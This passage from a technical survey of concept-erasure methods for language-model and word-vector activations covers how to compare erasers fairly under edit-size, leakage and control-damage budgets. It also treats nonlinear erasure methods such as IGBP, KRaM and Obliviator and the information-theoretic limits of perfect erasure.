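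Fereidouni and colleagues tested APP on Gemma-2-2B and four sparse autoencoders for it, using five datasets of labelled words or texts. They edited the last layer just before the model produced a label, then measured how far accuracy fell on the target concept and on the others, and how much perplexity rose. The table shows the results for topics of news stories. AURA, an earlier method, multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor that depends on how well the coordinate detects the concept. Full masking sets the most active coordinates to zero. The autoencoder in the table has about 65,000 features.

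| Edited representation | Method | Fall on the target topic (points) | Average fall on other topics (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's activations | APP | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Model's activations | AURA | 15.1 | 3.9 | 2.13 |
| Model's activations | Full masking | 28.4 | 18.7 | 16.91 |
| Autoencoder features | APP | 62.4 | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| Autoencoder features | AURA | 59.3 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
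| Autoencoder features | Full masking | 67.4 | 7.1 | 4.76 |

APP raised perplexity least in all 25 combinations of dataset and representation. It ranked first or second in 23 of them on selectivity (the fall on the target minus the average fall on the others), although AURA ranked first outright more often (14 times). APP was also more selective on autoencoder features than on the model's own activations in 38 of 40 comparisons. On a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, APP raised perplexity least in 8 of 10 cases. One large exception was part of speech on autoencoder features, where perplexity rose by 7.1 with APP and 2.5 with AURA.

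All of these accuracies come from the model's own frozen output layer, and a refitted probe might rank the methods differently. AURA multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor. Unless a factor is exactly zero, this edit is invertible, so a linear probe refitted on the same coordinates could recover everything, however selective AURA appears in the table. APP may do better against a refitted probe because it merges some values. However, it pushes many coordinates unusually close to zero at once when the target concept is present, and a nonlinear probe could learn to detect the concept from that pattern.

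## Comparing methods under the same budget

Most erasers can be set to different strengths, so each can produce a series of edits from weak to strong. To compare two erasers, a researcher has to pick one edit from each series, and which eraser does better can depend on the rule for picking them.

### What to hold equal

| Hold equal | Compare | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Edit size | Leakage | Which eraser removes more of the concept if activations may move only so far? |
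| Leakage | Edit size | Which eraser meets a required standard with the smaller edit? |
| Control damage | Leakage | Which eraser removes more at the same cost to a known attribute? |
| Directions deleted | Leakage | Which eraser picks better directions? |
| A probe's response | Control damage or the model's output | What else does each eraser change by the time a given probe stops detecting the concept? |

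Matching on edit size and matching on leakage give the same winner unless the two erasers' curves of leakage against edit size cross.

Some erasers can't match a budget exactly. INLP deletes whole directions, so it might be able to remove 5% or 9% of the variance but not 8%. Comparing methods at several budgets shows whether the result depends on how closely the available edits match a particular budget.

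The invented results below show how the ranking of two erasers can change. Eraser A deletes a few high-variance directions that contribute little to the control concept, while Eraser B deletes many low-variance directions that are important to it. The last column gives the share of positive examples that a frozen probe still detects.

| Edit | Directions deleted | Share of variance | Leakage (points) | Control damage (points) | Still detected |
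|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 1 | 4% | 12 | 0.5 | 20% |
| A, medium | 2 | 8% | 6 | 1 | 5% |
| A, strong | 4 | 16% | 2 | 3 | 1% |
| B, weak | 4 | 2% | 12 | 1 | 40% |
| B, medium | 8 | 4% | 6 | 3 | 15% |
| B, strong | 16 | 8% | 2 | 5 | 5% |

B needs a smaller edit than A for the same erasure because deleting low-variance directions changes the activations less. When each method removes 8% of the variance, B reduces leakage to 2 points and A reduces it to 6. B can reach 6 points with an edit half the size of A's.

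Method A has lower leakage than method B under both budgets. If the control concept may lose 3 points, A leaks 2 points and B leaks 6. If both methods delete four directions, A leaks 2 points and B leaks 12, because each direction A deletes holds more of the concept being erased.

When the frozen probe still detects 5% of the positives, A has done less damage to the control concept than B (1 point compared with 5), but a refitted probe recovers more of the erased concept after A than after B. A is the better choice for someone who needs to keep the control concept. B's smaller edit would matter only to someone with no labels for the attributes they want to keep, and in this example it would lead them to conclude wrongly that B does less damage.

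### The control-damage budget

Avitan and colleagues compare erasers by limiting control damage to a budget b of 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points. They count any improvement on the control concept as zero damage. For each budget, they report the edit within it whose leakage is closest to zero.

Suppose profession accuracy starts at 79%, and four increasingly strong edits lower it to 78.5%, 77%, 74.5% and 70% and leave leakages of 15, 8, 3 and 0 points. The reported leakage would be 15 points at the 1-point budget, 8 at the 3-point budget, 3 at the 5-point budget and 0 at the 10-point budget.

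The same accuracy budget can be stricter for one control concept than for another. If a control probe is 58% accurate and guessing gives 50%, a 10-point budget would let the edit destroy the control concept completely, because the probe has only 8 points to lose. Averaging over controls also hides damage to individual concepts. Avitan and colleagues used five control attributes for each facial attribute they erased and applied the budget to the mean accuracy, so a 1-point budget lets one control fall by 5 points if the other four stay the same.

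The choice of controls matters just as much. Avitan and colleagues ran two tests for each of 40 facial attributes, one with the five most correlated attributes as controls and one with the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated attributes included lipstick and heavy makeup, and the least correlated included straight hair and blurriness. At the 1-point budget, Obliviator had a permitted edit for 15 of the 40 attributes when the controls were the least correlated, and for 2 when they were the most correlated.

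### Coverage

Coverage is the number of test settings in which a method has at least one edit within the budget. Each setting is one combination of model, concept and controls. If a method has no edit within the budget in a setting, it has no leakage value there, so an average over the remaining settings leaves out its failures.

The next table shows this with five invented settings. Leakage before editing is 30 points in each, and a dash means that no edit met the budget.

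| Method | Easy 1 | Easy 2 | Hard 1 | Hard 2 | Hard 3 | Average where covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 of 5 |

X looks better on average, although Y does at least as well in every setting. One fix is to compare the methods only in settings where both meet the budget, where they tie at 0. Another is to score each failure as the leakage of the unedited activations, because making no edit always meets the budget. X's average leakage then rises to 18 points, while Y's stays at 2.

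Avitan and colleagues' results for LEACE on facial attributes show the same effect. With the most correlated controls, its average leakage was 3.9 points at the 1-point budget, 6.2 at the 3-point budget and 6.4 at the 5-point budget. LEACE makes only one edit for each attribute, so a looser budget can't make it erase less. The average rose because coverage grew from 20 attributes to 37 and then to all 40, and the added attributes were harder to erase. The 20 missing from the first average must have leaked about 8.9 points on average.

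The reported figures for Obliviator on language models are harder to interpret because two tables give different counts of the settings that met the 1-point budget. Average leakage is 0.0 over 13 of the 39 settings in one table and 4.3 over all 39 in the other. A reader who saw only the first table would think that Obliviator erased perfectly.

Restricting a comparison to cases that every method can handle may remove the hard ones. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) used three erasers to find out which concepts image classifiers rely on, and kept only images that all three could handle. One eraser, SpLiCE, rebuilds each activation from a few concept vectors, so it can change the classifier's prediction even when it erases nothing. This often left no usable images for the two VGG19 classifiers,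 so Canizales and colleagues dropped SpLiCE there. Readers need to know about such exclusions because they are failures of the method.

### Setting the strength with a probe

To compare erasers whose strength settings use different scales, a researcher can search for the strength at which each produces the same response from a probe. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, did this for methods that remove objects from the output of SDXL-Turbo, an image generator, by weakening features of a sparse autoencoder. The search has three steps:

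1. Train a linear probe on unedited activations to distinguish patches of an image that contain the object from patches that don't.
2. Apply the probe to held-out images and keep the patches where it correctly detects the object.
3. Find the weakest edit after which the probe still detects the object in at most 5% of those patches, by repeatedly halving the range of possible strengths.

The search halves a range of 50 twelve times, narrowing it to about 0.01, and takes about 104 billion arithmetic operations per object. The usual alternative is a grid search, which generates images at each of several strengths and scores them. It takes about 30.6 quadrillion operations.

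Baker compared methods of choosing which features to weaken, using both ways of setting the strength. The score is the average of the share of target images from which the object disappeared and the share of other images whose objects were still recognisable.

| Method | Strength from the probe | Strength from the grid search |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 |
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 |
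| Optimal sparse probing | 0.830 | 0.804 |

The four methods are within 2 points of each other when a probe sets the strength, but up to 16 points apart when a grid search does. In a separate test of adding objects to images, SAeUron came first of the four when a probe set the strength, but third when Baker reused the removal strengths from the grid search.

Edits that produce the same probe response can erase the concept to different degrees, because the probe is frozen and reads only one layer. The target for the search was that the probe detect the object in at most 5% of the patches, but a separate classifier still recognised the object in 28% to 33% of the target images. Baker points out that later layers and the text prompt can restore the object.

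The search can also fail to reach the target. A fifth method, CASL, never reached it within its range, so Baker ran it at the strongest setting allowed. CASL was therefore not compared at an equal probe response, so studies should report how many searches hit the end of the range, in the same way as coverage.

### Random directions as a control

A control edit disturbs the activations without targeting the concept. It tests whether the disturbance alone could explain a change in the model's behaviour. The most common control edit deletes a random direction from the activations.

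If u is a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions, then for any activation x the average squared length that the edit removes is

E[(uᵀx)²] = ‖x‖² / d.

With 4,096 coordinates, a random direction holds on average 0.024% of the activation's squared length, so erasing it typically moves the activation by about 1.6% of its norm. A concept direction may hold far more. If it held 8%, matching the size of that edit would take about 328 random directions. Erasing random directions can therefore match the concept erasure in rank or in size, but not in both.

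Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used this control on 29 language models and 17 concepts. Henry deleted each concept's direction, taken as the direction of the mean gap, and measured the separation between the classes at the final layer, relative to their spread. Deleting the concept's direction reduced this separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. It reduced the separation more than any of ten random directions did in all 472 combinations of model and concept included, but Henry had excluded 21 others where it did not reduce the separation at all.

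The result shows that deleting just any single direction would not have had the same effect, but an equally large edit elsewhere still might have. Henry also warns against quoting the ratio of the concept direction's effect to a random direction's, which had a median of 2,552. A random direction's effect is roughly 1/d, where d is the model's width, so doubling the width roughly doubles the ratio even if the concept direction works no better.

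Deleting a random direction of "equal norm" may not remove an equal amount from the activations. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) studied prompts that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes answered with a clarifying question. Deleting a direction associated with this behaviour at every layer reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on 50 prompts, while deleting a random direction "of equal norm" left 19. Both directions were vectors of length 1, but deleting them probably removed very different amounts from the activations. Jalal-Kamali did check that the random edit had some effect, and found that it changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses.

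When two edits are compared, they should also cover the same number of layers. Henry tested whether the best layers to edit are those where a concept's direction has stopped changing from one layer to the next. Henry first edited an average of 2.57 such layers but only one control layer, and the chosen layers outperformed the control in 94.5% of cases. When Henry edited one control layer at a similar depth for each chosen layer, the chosen layers outperformed the controls in 53.3% of cases, which was no better than chance.

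### Matching the size of the control edit

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a size-matched control in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They tested whether a language model uses the same sparse-autoencoder features when it answers directly as when it first writes out its reasoning. They removed the features active in both cases and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

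The control set contained features that were active only when the model answered directly. Features were added in random order until removing the set would subtract a vector about as long as the one subtracted by removing the shared features. If the two edits have different effects, size alone can't explain the difference.

The control edit had substantial effects in some cases, although Wang and colleagues describe its effects as close to zero. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, it lowered the answer's probability by an average of 7.8 percentage points, with a range of 1.7 to 17.3. The largest drop was for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. The upper bound in that case, from removing as many of the model's strongest features as there were shared ones, was a drop of 36.6 points. The control edit was similar in length to the shared edit and had nearly half the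 effect of the upper bound.

The control edit may also be smaller than intended. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 13.4 shared features but only 4.2 that were active just for the direct answer. The control could easily run out of these features before the lengths match, so the length each control edit reached is worth reporting.

A control for an orthogonal projection can match both its rank and its size by deleting one other direction with the same variance as the concept direction. Researchers can construct this direction from two principal directions of the data. If the concept direction has a variance of 5 and the principal directions have variances of 9 and 1, the direction halfway between the principal directions also has a variance of 5, because they are uncorrelated. Repeating this with other pairs shows how much the effect varies between edits of the same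 size, as long as none of the control directions lies close to the concept direction.

### Choosing the best edit on the test data

Avitan and colleagues choose each eraser's best permitted step using the same test-row measurements they report, so an eraser that takes more steps is more likely to have one that looks good by luck.

Suppose the true leakage is 2 points at every step, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each step then has a 6% chance of a measurement within half a point of zero, which would count as "at chance". The chance that this happens at least once is 46% with ten steps and 98% with sixty. Real steps share the same test rows, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller, but it still favours erasers with many steps over LEACE, which has only one.

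The choice also favours steps where the control concept's accuracy happened to be high. Choosing the step on validation rows and measuring it once on the test rows fixes both problems.

### Tuning one method more than another

Baker tried seven strengths for most methods in the grid search. For SAeUron, Baker also tried eight feature counts, giving 56 combinations. That is how SAeUron normally works, but part of its lead in the grid-search column may come from the larger search. Baker also notes that the search used the same 50 artistic styles as the final test, so the test was not fully independent of the search.

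A comparison can also adjust one method's settings for each activation while keeping the other's fixed. Avitan and colleagues compared MANCE with an unconstrained variant to test whether keeping edits close to natural activations helps. MANCE subtracts λ times an activation's component along the chosen direction, choosing λ for each activation to stay within a step limit. The variant used a fixed λ of 29.31 throughout, the average of the values used by MANCE's strongest version.

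Matching the average λ doesn't match the distances moved. Suppose the limit is 1, and two activations have components of 0.02 and 1. MANCE would use a λ of 50 for the first and 1 for the second, moving both by 1. Under the same formula, using the average λ of 25.5 for both would move the first by 0.51 and the second by 25.5. The variant may therefore do worse because its steps are the wrong length, whatever their direction. Choosing its strength on validation rows, or matching the distances moved, would have been a fairer test.

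### Budgets smaller than the sampling error

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.8 points with 2,400 test items and 2.3 points with 300. If the accuracies before and after an edit come from separate sets of items, the standard error of their difference is 1.2 and 3.3 points, respectively. Whether an edit appears to stay within a 1-point budget would then depend mostly on noise.

Using the same items before and after the edit makes the comparison much tighter, because only items whose result changes contribute to the error. Suppose that out of 2,400 items, 60 change from right to wrong and 36 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 1 point, with a standard error of

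√(60 + 36) / 2,400 = 0.41 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the damage runs from 0.2 to 1.8 points, so even here an edit that appears to meet a 1-point budget exactly could do nearly twice that much damage. With 300 items and the same rates of change, the standard error is about 1.2 points. Avitan and colleagues average five control attributes for faces, which reduces the standard error, but not by much if the same images cause errors on several attributes. Refitting the probe from different random starting points adds variation that these figures don't include.

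Jalal-Kamali's experiment shows that paired data can be informative even with 50 prompts. Deleting the behaviour's direction changed 14 responses from clarifying questions to answers and 2 from answers to clarifying questions. If both kinds of change were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.004 by McNemar's exact test.

### What a comparison should report

- The size of each edit, measured after the edit, along with the number of directions deleted and layers edited.
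- The leakage that refitted probes find, the type of probe and its weight penalty, and the leakage before any edit.
- The accuracy on every control concept before and after the edit, next to its chance floor.
- Results at several budgets, with coverage at each one.
- Average leakage over the settings that all methods cover, and again over all settings with failures counted at the leakage of the unedited activations.
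- How many strengths or steps the researchers tried for each method, and which rows they used to choose between them.
- The effect of control edits, with the size and rank that each one reached.
- Confidence intervals for the differences between methods, calculated from the same test items.

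## Removing information that nonlinear probes can find

LEACE makes the class means equal, but nonlinear probes can use any other difference between the classes, such as a difference in spread. In the earlier example of two classes with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 3, a nonlinear probe was right 74% of the time. Squaring the coordinate x turns the difference in spread into a difference in means, because x² averages 1 in one class and 9 in the other.

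The difference between classes may not show up in any single coordinate. Suppose two coordinates are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both classes, but their correlation is 0.8 in class A and −0.8 in class B. Neither coordinate predicts the class by itself, and LEACE changes nothing because the means already match. But the product x₁x₂ is usually positive in class A and negative in class B, so a nonlinear probe that predicts the class from its sign is right 79.5% of the time.

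### Covariance matching

For such cases, Avitan and colleagues follow LEACE with a second closed-form step called CovMatch. It subtracts one class's covariance matrix from the other's, giving ΔΣ = Σ₊ − Σ₋, and deletes the two directions in which the variances differ most. These are the eigenvectors of ΔΣ with the largest absolute eigenvalues.

In the example above, those directions are the two diagonals. Along (1, 1), the variance is 1.8 in class A and 0.2 in class B, and along (1, −1) these values are swapped. Deleting only one diagonal would leave the classes with standard deviations that differ by a factor of 3 along the other, and a nonlinear probe would again classify 74% of examples correctly.

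Despite its name, the method deletes directions instead of equalising the variances along them, so the edit can be large. If the classes are equally common, each deleted direction adds at least half its eigenvalue to the mean squared edit. The projection also sets the deleted components to zero rather than to their mean, which makes the edit larger than necessary whenever that mean is nonzero.

Avitan and colleagues measured how much information about three concepts remained after erasure in 13 language models, using activations from halfway through each model. The concepts were sycophancy (whether an answer panders to the user), gender in the biographies, and whether a response was safe. The table gives the average accuracy of refitted nonlinear probes.

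| Concept | Chance floor | After LEACE | After LEACE and covariance matching | Remaining leakage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 0.3 |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 14.8 |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 11.5 |

For sycophancy, probe accuracy fell exactly to the chance floor in 12 of the 13 models. In Mistral-7B, it was 92.0% after LEACE and 55.1% after covariance matching, so two directions accounted for everything the probe could find. For gender, accuracy stayed above the floor in every model, ranging from 56.2% in Gemma-2-9B to 81.5% in Mistral-7B. The safety average covers an even wider range, with four models at the floor and Llama-3.2-3B at 82.1%.

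The probes in these tests sometimes missed information. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy was at the floor after LEACE but rose to 60.6% after covariance matching. Deleting more directions can't add information, so the probe used after LEACE must have missed some. Information about sycophancy may therefore also remain, even though the probe found none.

Some information can survive because the covariances differ in more than two directions, although Avitan and colleagues report that deleting a third direction did not help. Classes can also differ in ways that means and covariances don't capture. For example, a coordinate might be 1 or −1 with equal probability in class A, while in class B it is 0 half the time, √2 a quarter of the time, and −√2 a quarter of the time. Both classes then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but a nonlinear probe can still tell them apart every time.

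### Moving activations to a probe's decision boundary

Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) uses a nonlinear probe to find what to remove. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, designed it as an extension of INLP. Let f(x) be the probe's score, which is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero on the decision boundary. Each round has two steps:

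1. Train a new neural probe on the current activations.
2. Move each activation x to x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖², where the gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

If the probe is linear, the second step puts every activation exactly on the boundary, and the method is then the same as INLP. If the boundary is curved, the activation lands where the boundary would be if the probe's score kept changing at its local rate.

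IGBP uses the probe's score instead of the gradient of its ordinary training loss. That gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct class. At p = 0.99, this factor is only 0.01, whereas the score is 4.6, so following the loss gradient would hardly move the activations that reveal the concept most clearly.

The single coordinate with standard deviations of 1 and 3 shows why IGBP needs several rounds. The best probe's score is (4/9)x² − 1.10, which is zero at x = ±1.57, and IGBP moves x to x/2 + 1.24/x. This moves both 1 and 2.47 to 1.74, so no later probe can separate them. But it moves 0.1 to 12.4. The narrower class has more values near zero, so very large values now indicate that class, and a refitted probe is right 58% of the time.

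The same example shows that IGBP does not limit the size of the edit. The step has length |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, which can be very large where the score is almost flat. In this example the mean squared edit is infinite, because values close to zero move arbitrarily far. A neural probe's score will have a different shape, but the formula still allows very large steps.

Iskander and colleagues tested IGBP on word vectors, with new classifiers trying to tell male-biased from female-biased words. Chance is 50%.

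| Eraser | Linear classifier | Classifier with a radial kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelized concept erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

IGBP removed far more of the nonlinear information than the other methods, but left about 20 points. It did little damage to word meaning: the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings fell only from 0.400 to 0.387. On the language models, Avitan and colleagues found that average leakage was 11.5 points after IGBP and 19.1 after LEACE when control concepts could lose at most one point.

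### Kernel and rate-distortion methods

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two activations are. It equals the inner product of longer feature vectors, one computed from each activation. For example, the kernel (xᵀx′)² corresponds to features that are products of two coordinates. Kernelized concept erasure applies linear erasure to such features, so with this kernel it could detect the difference in correlation in the earlier example.

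This protection often fails against other probes because a different kernel has different features. Suppose one coordinate is always 1 in class A and always −1 in class B. The kernel (xᵀx′)² provides only the feature x², which is 1 in both classes. An eraser using this kernel has nothing to remove, yet a linear probe is right every time. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* points out that even changing a kernel's settings changes its features. In Iskander and colleagues' test, a classifier with a radial kernel did slightly better after kernelized erasure than after INLP.

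KRaM, from Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, instead trains a neural network to rearrange the activations. It measures the volume that a set of outputs occupies by the number of bits needed to encode them with a fixed precision. If the rows of U are the outputs,

R(U) = ½ log₂ det(I + cUUᵀ),

where c is a constant. A second quantity, R(U|K), multiplies each entry of UUᵀ by the similarity of the two labels, which for a categorical concept is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The network maximises

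R(U|K) − λ|R(U) − b|,

where b is the volume of the original activations. The first term pushes members of the same class apart, and the second keeps the overall volume roughly constant, so the classes have to spread into each other. Without the second term, the whole set can expand with the classes still separate. Shrinking the set instead would make the classes overlap, but would also destroy most other information.

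With two equally common classes, this objective depends only on each class's average of uuᵀ, where u is an output vector, and it is highest when the two averages are equal. KRaM therefore matches something close to the classes' covariances after a learned nonlinear map. The objective alone doesn't guarantee erasure, because if one class's outputs were the negatives of the other's, the averages would match but the classes could still be easy to separate.

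In Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, KRaM reduced a neural probe's accuracy on gender in word vectors from 100% to 52.6%. The overlap between each word's nearest neighbours before and after the edit was 0.65, on a scale where random vectors score 0.50. On BERT's activations for tweets, accuracy on the author's race fell from 87.7% to 54.0%, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.5% to 72.4%. KRaM can also erase numerical concepts by using a kernel that gives nearby numbers a high similarity. It works less well on some models. Akbari and colleagues found that it reduced profession accuracy almost to chance on GPT-2's activations for the biographies.

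### Obliviator

Obliviator tries to make the activations statistically independent of the concept, which would defeat every reader. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC considers smooth functions of the activation and of the label, and adds up the squared covariances between matched pairs of them. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH),

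where K contains the similarities between activations, L contains the similarities between labels, and H subtracts the averages. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian one, the true HSIC is zero only if activation and label are independent.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and label similarity is 1 for matching labels and 0 otherwise. HSIC is then a quarter of the difference between the average similarity of activations with the same label and the average similarity of activations with different labels. For example, let class A have the values 1 and −1, and class B have 3 and −3. If similarity is the product xx′, both averages are zero, so HSIC is zero even though the classes have different values. If similarity is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the averages are 0.53 and 0.07, and HSIC is about 0.12. With this similarity, HSIC would be zero if both classes had the same values.

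Each round of Obliviator has two steps. In the first, an encoder (a neural network with one hidden layer) turns the round's input xᵢ into an output u, and training minimises

HSIC(u, Z) − τ₁HSIC(u, x) − τ₂HSIC(u, xᵢ) − τ₃HSIC(u, Y).

The first term removes the concept Z. The others preserve information about the original activation x, the round's input xᵢ and the labels Y of a task such as predicting profession. The last term is optional, since task labels may not be available. Akbari and colleagues keep the x and xᵢ terms even when they have task labels, because HSIC is a single sum, and training may lose the parts that contribute little to it. A weak trace of profession may depend more strongly on the original activation than on the profession labels.

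The second step makes the useful information easier for the next encoder to find. It selects the functions of u that covary most with x, xᵢ and Y, subject to having zero covariance with the concept in the kernel's feature space. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it has an exact solution. The values of the selected functions become the input to the next round, and the rounds repeat until refitted probes perform close to chance.

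Training one encoder without these rounds did not work. Gender and profession accuracy both fell at first, then levelled off and fluctuated while gender accuracy was still above chance. With a deeper encoder, neural probes found no gender information, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel still predicted gender with around 80% accuracy. After the second step had reduced the number of coordinates, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine. They had failed earlier because the information was hard to learn. An auditor should therefore try several types of probe, and compressing the edited activations before probing them may help.

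The number of functions chosen in the second step determines how many coordinates the output has. At one stage on a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict profession, the output had three coordinates, compared with 768 in the original activation. Because of this mismatch, the size of the edit can be undefined, and the output cannot go back into the network. A researcher who needs an edit size could train a regression to predict the original activation from the output. The prediction has the right number of coordinates and can't reveal more about the concept than the output did. The distance between the prediction and the original activation would then include the effects of both the erasure and the regression.

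### What the last stretch to chance costs

Akbari and colleagues plotted task accuracy against the best probe's accuracy on the erased concept after every round. They used the biographies and two sets of tweets, with activations from BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B, DeepSeek-7B and DeepMoji, an older model trained on emoji. The next table shows how many seconds Obliviator took to lower gender accuracy on the biographies.

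| Activations | Profession labels used | 99.4% to 70% | 70% to 65% | 65% to 60% | 60% to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 22 | 27 | 108 | 324 |
| BERT | Yes | 27 | 72 | 154 | 488 |
| DeepSeek-7B | No | 74 | 68 | 95 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Yes | 156 | 100 | 390 | 1,070 |

When the eraser ran on BERT without profession labels, removing the last 6 points of probe accuracy took two thirds of the time. Each of those points took nearly 70 times as long as a point at the start. The slowdown was more extreme on fine-tuned BERT when the eraser used profession labels. Reducing accuracy from 63% to chance took 5,596 of the 5,900 seconds.

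Besides taking time, erasure can lose information, and the loss depends heavily on how the concept and the task overlap. Akbari and colleagues showed this by skewing the data in an existing set of tweets labelled by race. The table gives accuracy on sentiment. In the column headed 80%, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English.

| Accuracy on race | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
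|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Reducing race accuracy from 65% to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by 0.3 points with balanced data and by 6.2 points with the 80% split. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to skewed samples giving a biased estimate of the dependence. A simpler explanation is that race and sentiment are correlated in such a sample, so making the activations independent of race must also remove some information about sentiment. At the 80% split, reducing race accuracy from 75% to 65% lowered sentiment accuracy slightly more than the step from 65% to 55% did.

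The trade-off also depends on the model. With profession labels, Obliviator completely erased gender from DeepSeek's activations with only a mild loss in profession accuracy, but the loss was larger on BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. The trade-off also depends partly on the erasure method, since Simai and colleagues' method kept profession far more predictable than Obliviator did at the same gender accuracy on BERT.

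A strict limit on damage could keep Obliviator from removing the last of the gender information. Avitan and colleagues found that Obliviator did not reduce the accuracy of gender prediction to chance in any of their 13 language models when profession accuracy could fall by at most 5 points.

### The limits of perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information any eraser can keep if it removes a concept completely. It measures information in bits. The entropy H(x) is roughly the average number of bits needed to identify an activation, and the mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits that a provides about b. Erasure is perfect when I(r(x); Z) = 0. The analysis makes five assumptions:

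- The eraser sees the activation but not the label.
- Only finitely many activations are possible.
- The concept has finitely many classes.
- No activation can occur in more than one class.
- There are more possible activations than classes.

Under these assumptions, perfect erasure is always possible, and the information it keeps has an upper bound:

I(r(x); x) ≤ H(x|Z),

where H(x|Z) is the entropy of the activation for someone who already knows its class. The proof uses the identity

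I(r(x); x) = I(r(x); Z) + I(r(x); x|Z) − I(r(x); Z|x).

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is zero because the eraser does not use the label. The remaining term is at most H(x|Z).

Since each activation belongs to only one class, H(x|Z) equals H(x) − H(Z). Perfect erasure must therefore remove at least as much information as the entropy of the concept, H(Z), which is at most one bit for a binary concept. For gender in the biographies, 53.7% of which are about men, it is 0.996 bits.

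An eraser that gives each activation one fixed output reaches the bound only if the classes have the same number of possible activations and the same list of probabilities. To reach it, the eraser pairs each activation in one class with an equally probable one in the other and gives both the same output. Suppose the only activations are for male surgeons, male nurses, female surgeons and female nurses, all equally common. Identifying one takes 2 bits. Giving both surgeon activations one output and both nurse activations another hides gender and keeps 1 bit, the profession.

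Merging male surgeons with female nurses, and male nurses with female surgeons, also hides gender and keeps 1 bit, but it hides profession too. The bound depends only on the number of bits kept, not on whether they are useful, so an eraser can reach it without preserving the control concepts. Limiting the edit size can help, because it favours merging activations that are already close together.

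When the classes have different probabilities, the paper chooses one output distribution and assigns outputs at random so that every class has that distribution. It uses an approximate algorithm to look for the assignment that keeps the most information, because the exact problem is computationally hard. The paper treats the bound as unreachable in this case, which is true only if the outputs are fixed rather than random. Suppose men and women are equally common, and half the men and a quarter of the women are surgeons. An eraser with three outputs can work as follows.

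| Output | Men | Women | Probability for each gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half the surgeons | All the surgeons | 1/4 |
| 2 | All the nurses | Two thirds of the nurses | 1/2 |
| 3 | Half the surgeons | One third of the nurses | 1/4 |

Each output is equally likely for men and women, so the outputs give no information about gender. Someone who knows the gender can work out the profession from any output, which is the condition for reaching the bound, so this eraser keeps the maximum of 0.91 bits. The paper suggests either gender's own distribution as a good candidate for the common one, but using it keeps at most 0.66 bits.

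The paper also considers erasers that leave some of the concept. An eraser that keeps more than H(x|Z) bits of the information in x must leak at least the excess about Z. In the first example, H(x|Z) is 1 bit, so keeping 1.5 of the 2 bits would leak at least half a bit about gender.

These results are hard to apply to real activations, which vary continuously and rarely repeat. An eraser could pair up the activations in a dataset and merge each pair, but it would have no pairing for a new activation. In tests on word vectors and text embeddings from OpenAI, the researchers had to estimate the distributions. Their method leaked less information about the concept than the earlier methods they tested, but on real data they could not confirm that it reached the bound.

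### Whether any edit can stop every reader

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every probe from finding a concept generally destroys other information, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. To see why that knowledge matters, suppose each of three coordinates is 1 or −1 at random, and the class is A when their product is positive. Both classes have the same means and covariances, and any two coordinates together carry no information about the class, but all three determine it.

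Setting any one of the three coordinates to zero erases the concept and removes one bit of information, the least the bound allows. Someone who did not know where the concept was might have to delete many coordinates to be sure of erasing it. A designer who knows the distribution can therefore sometimes erase a concept perfectly while losing little information, which is consistent with the conjecture.

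Obliviator reduced the accuracy of several kinds of probe to chance, in some cases with little loss of task performance, but those results cover only the probes and tasks tested. Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

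## Limiting each step by the distance to nearby activations

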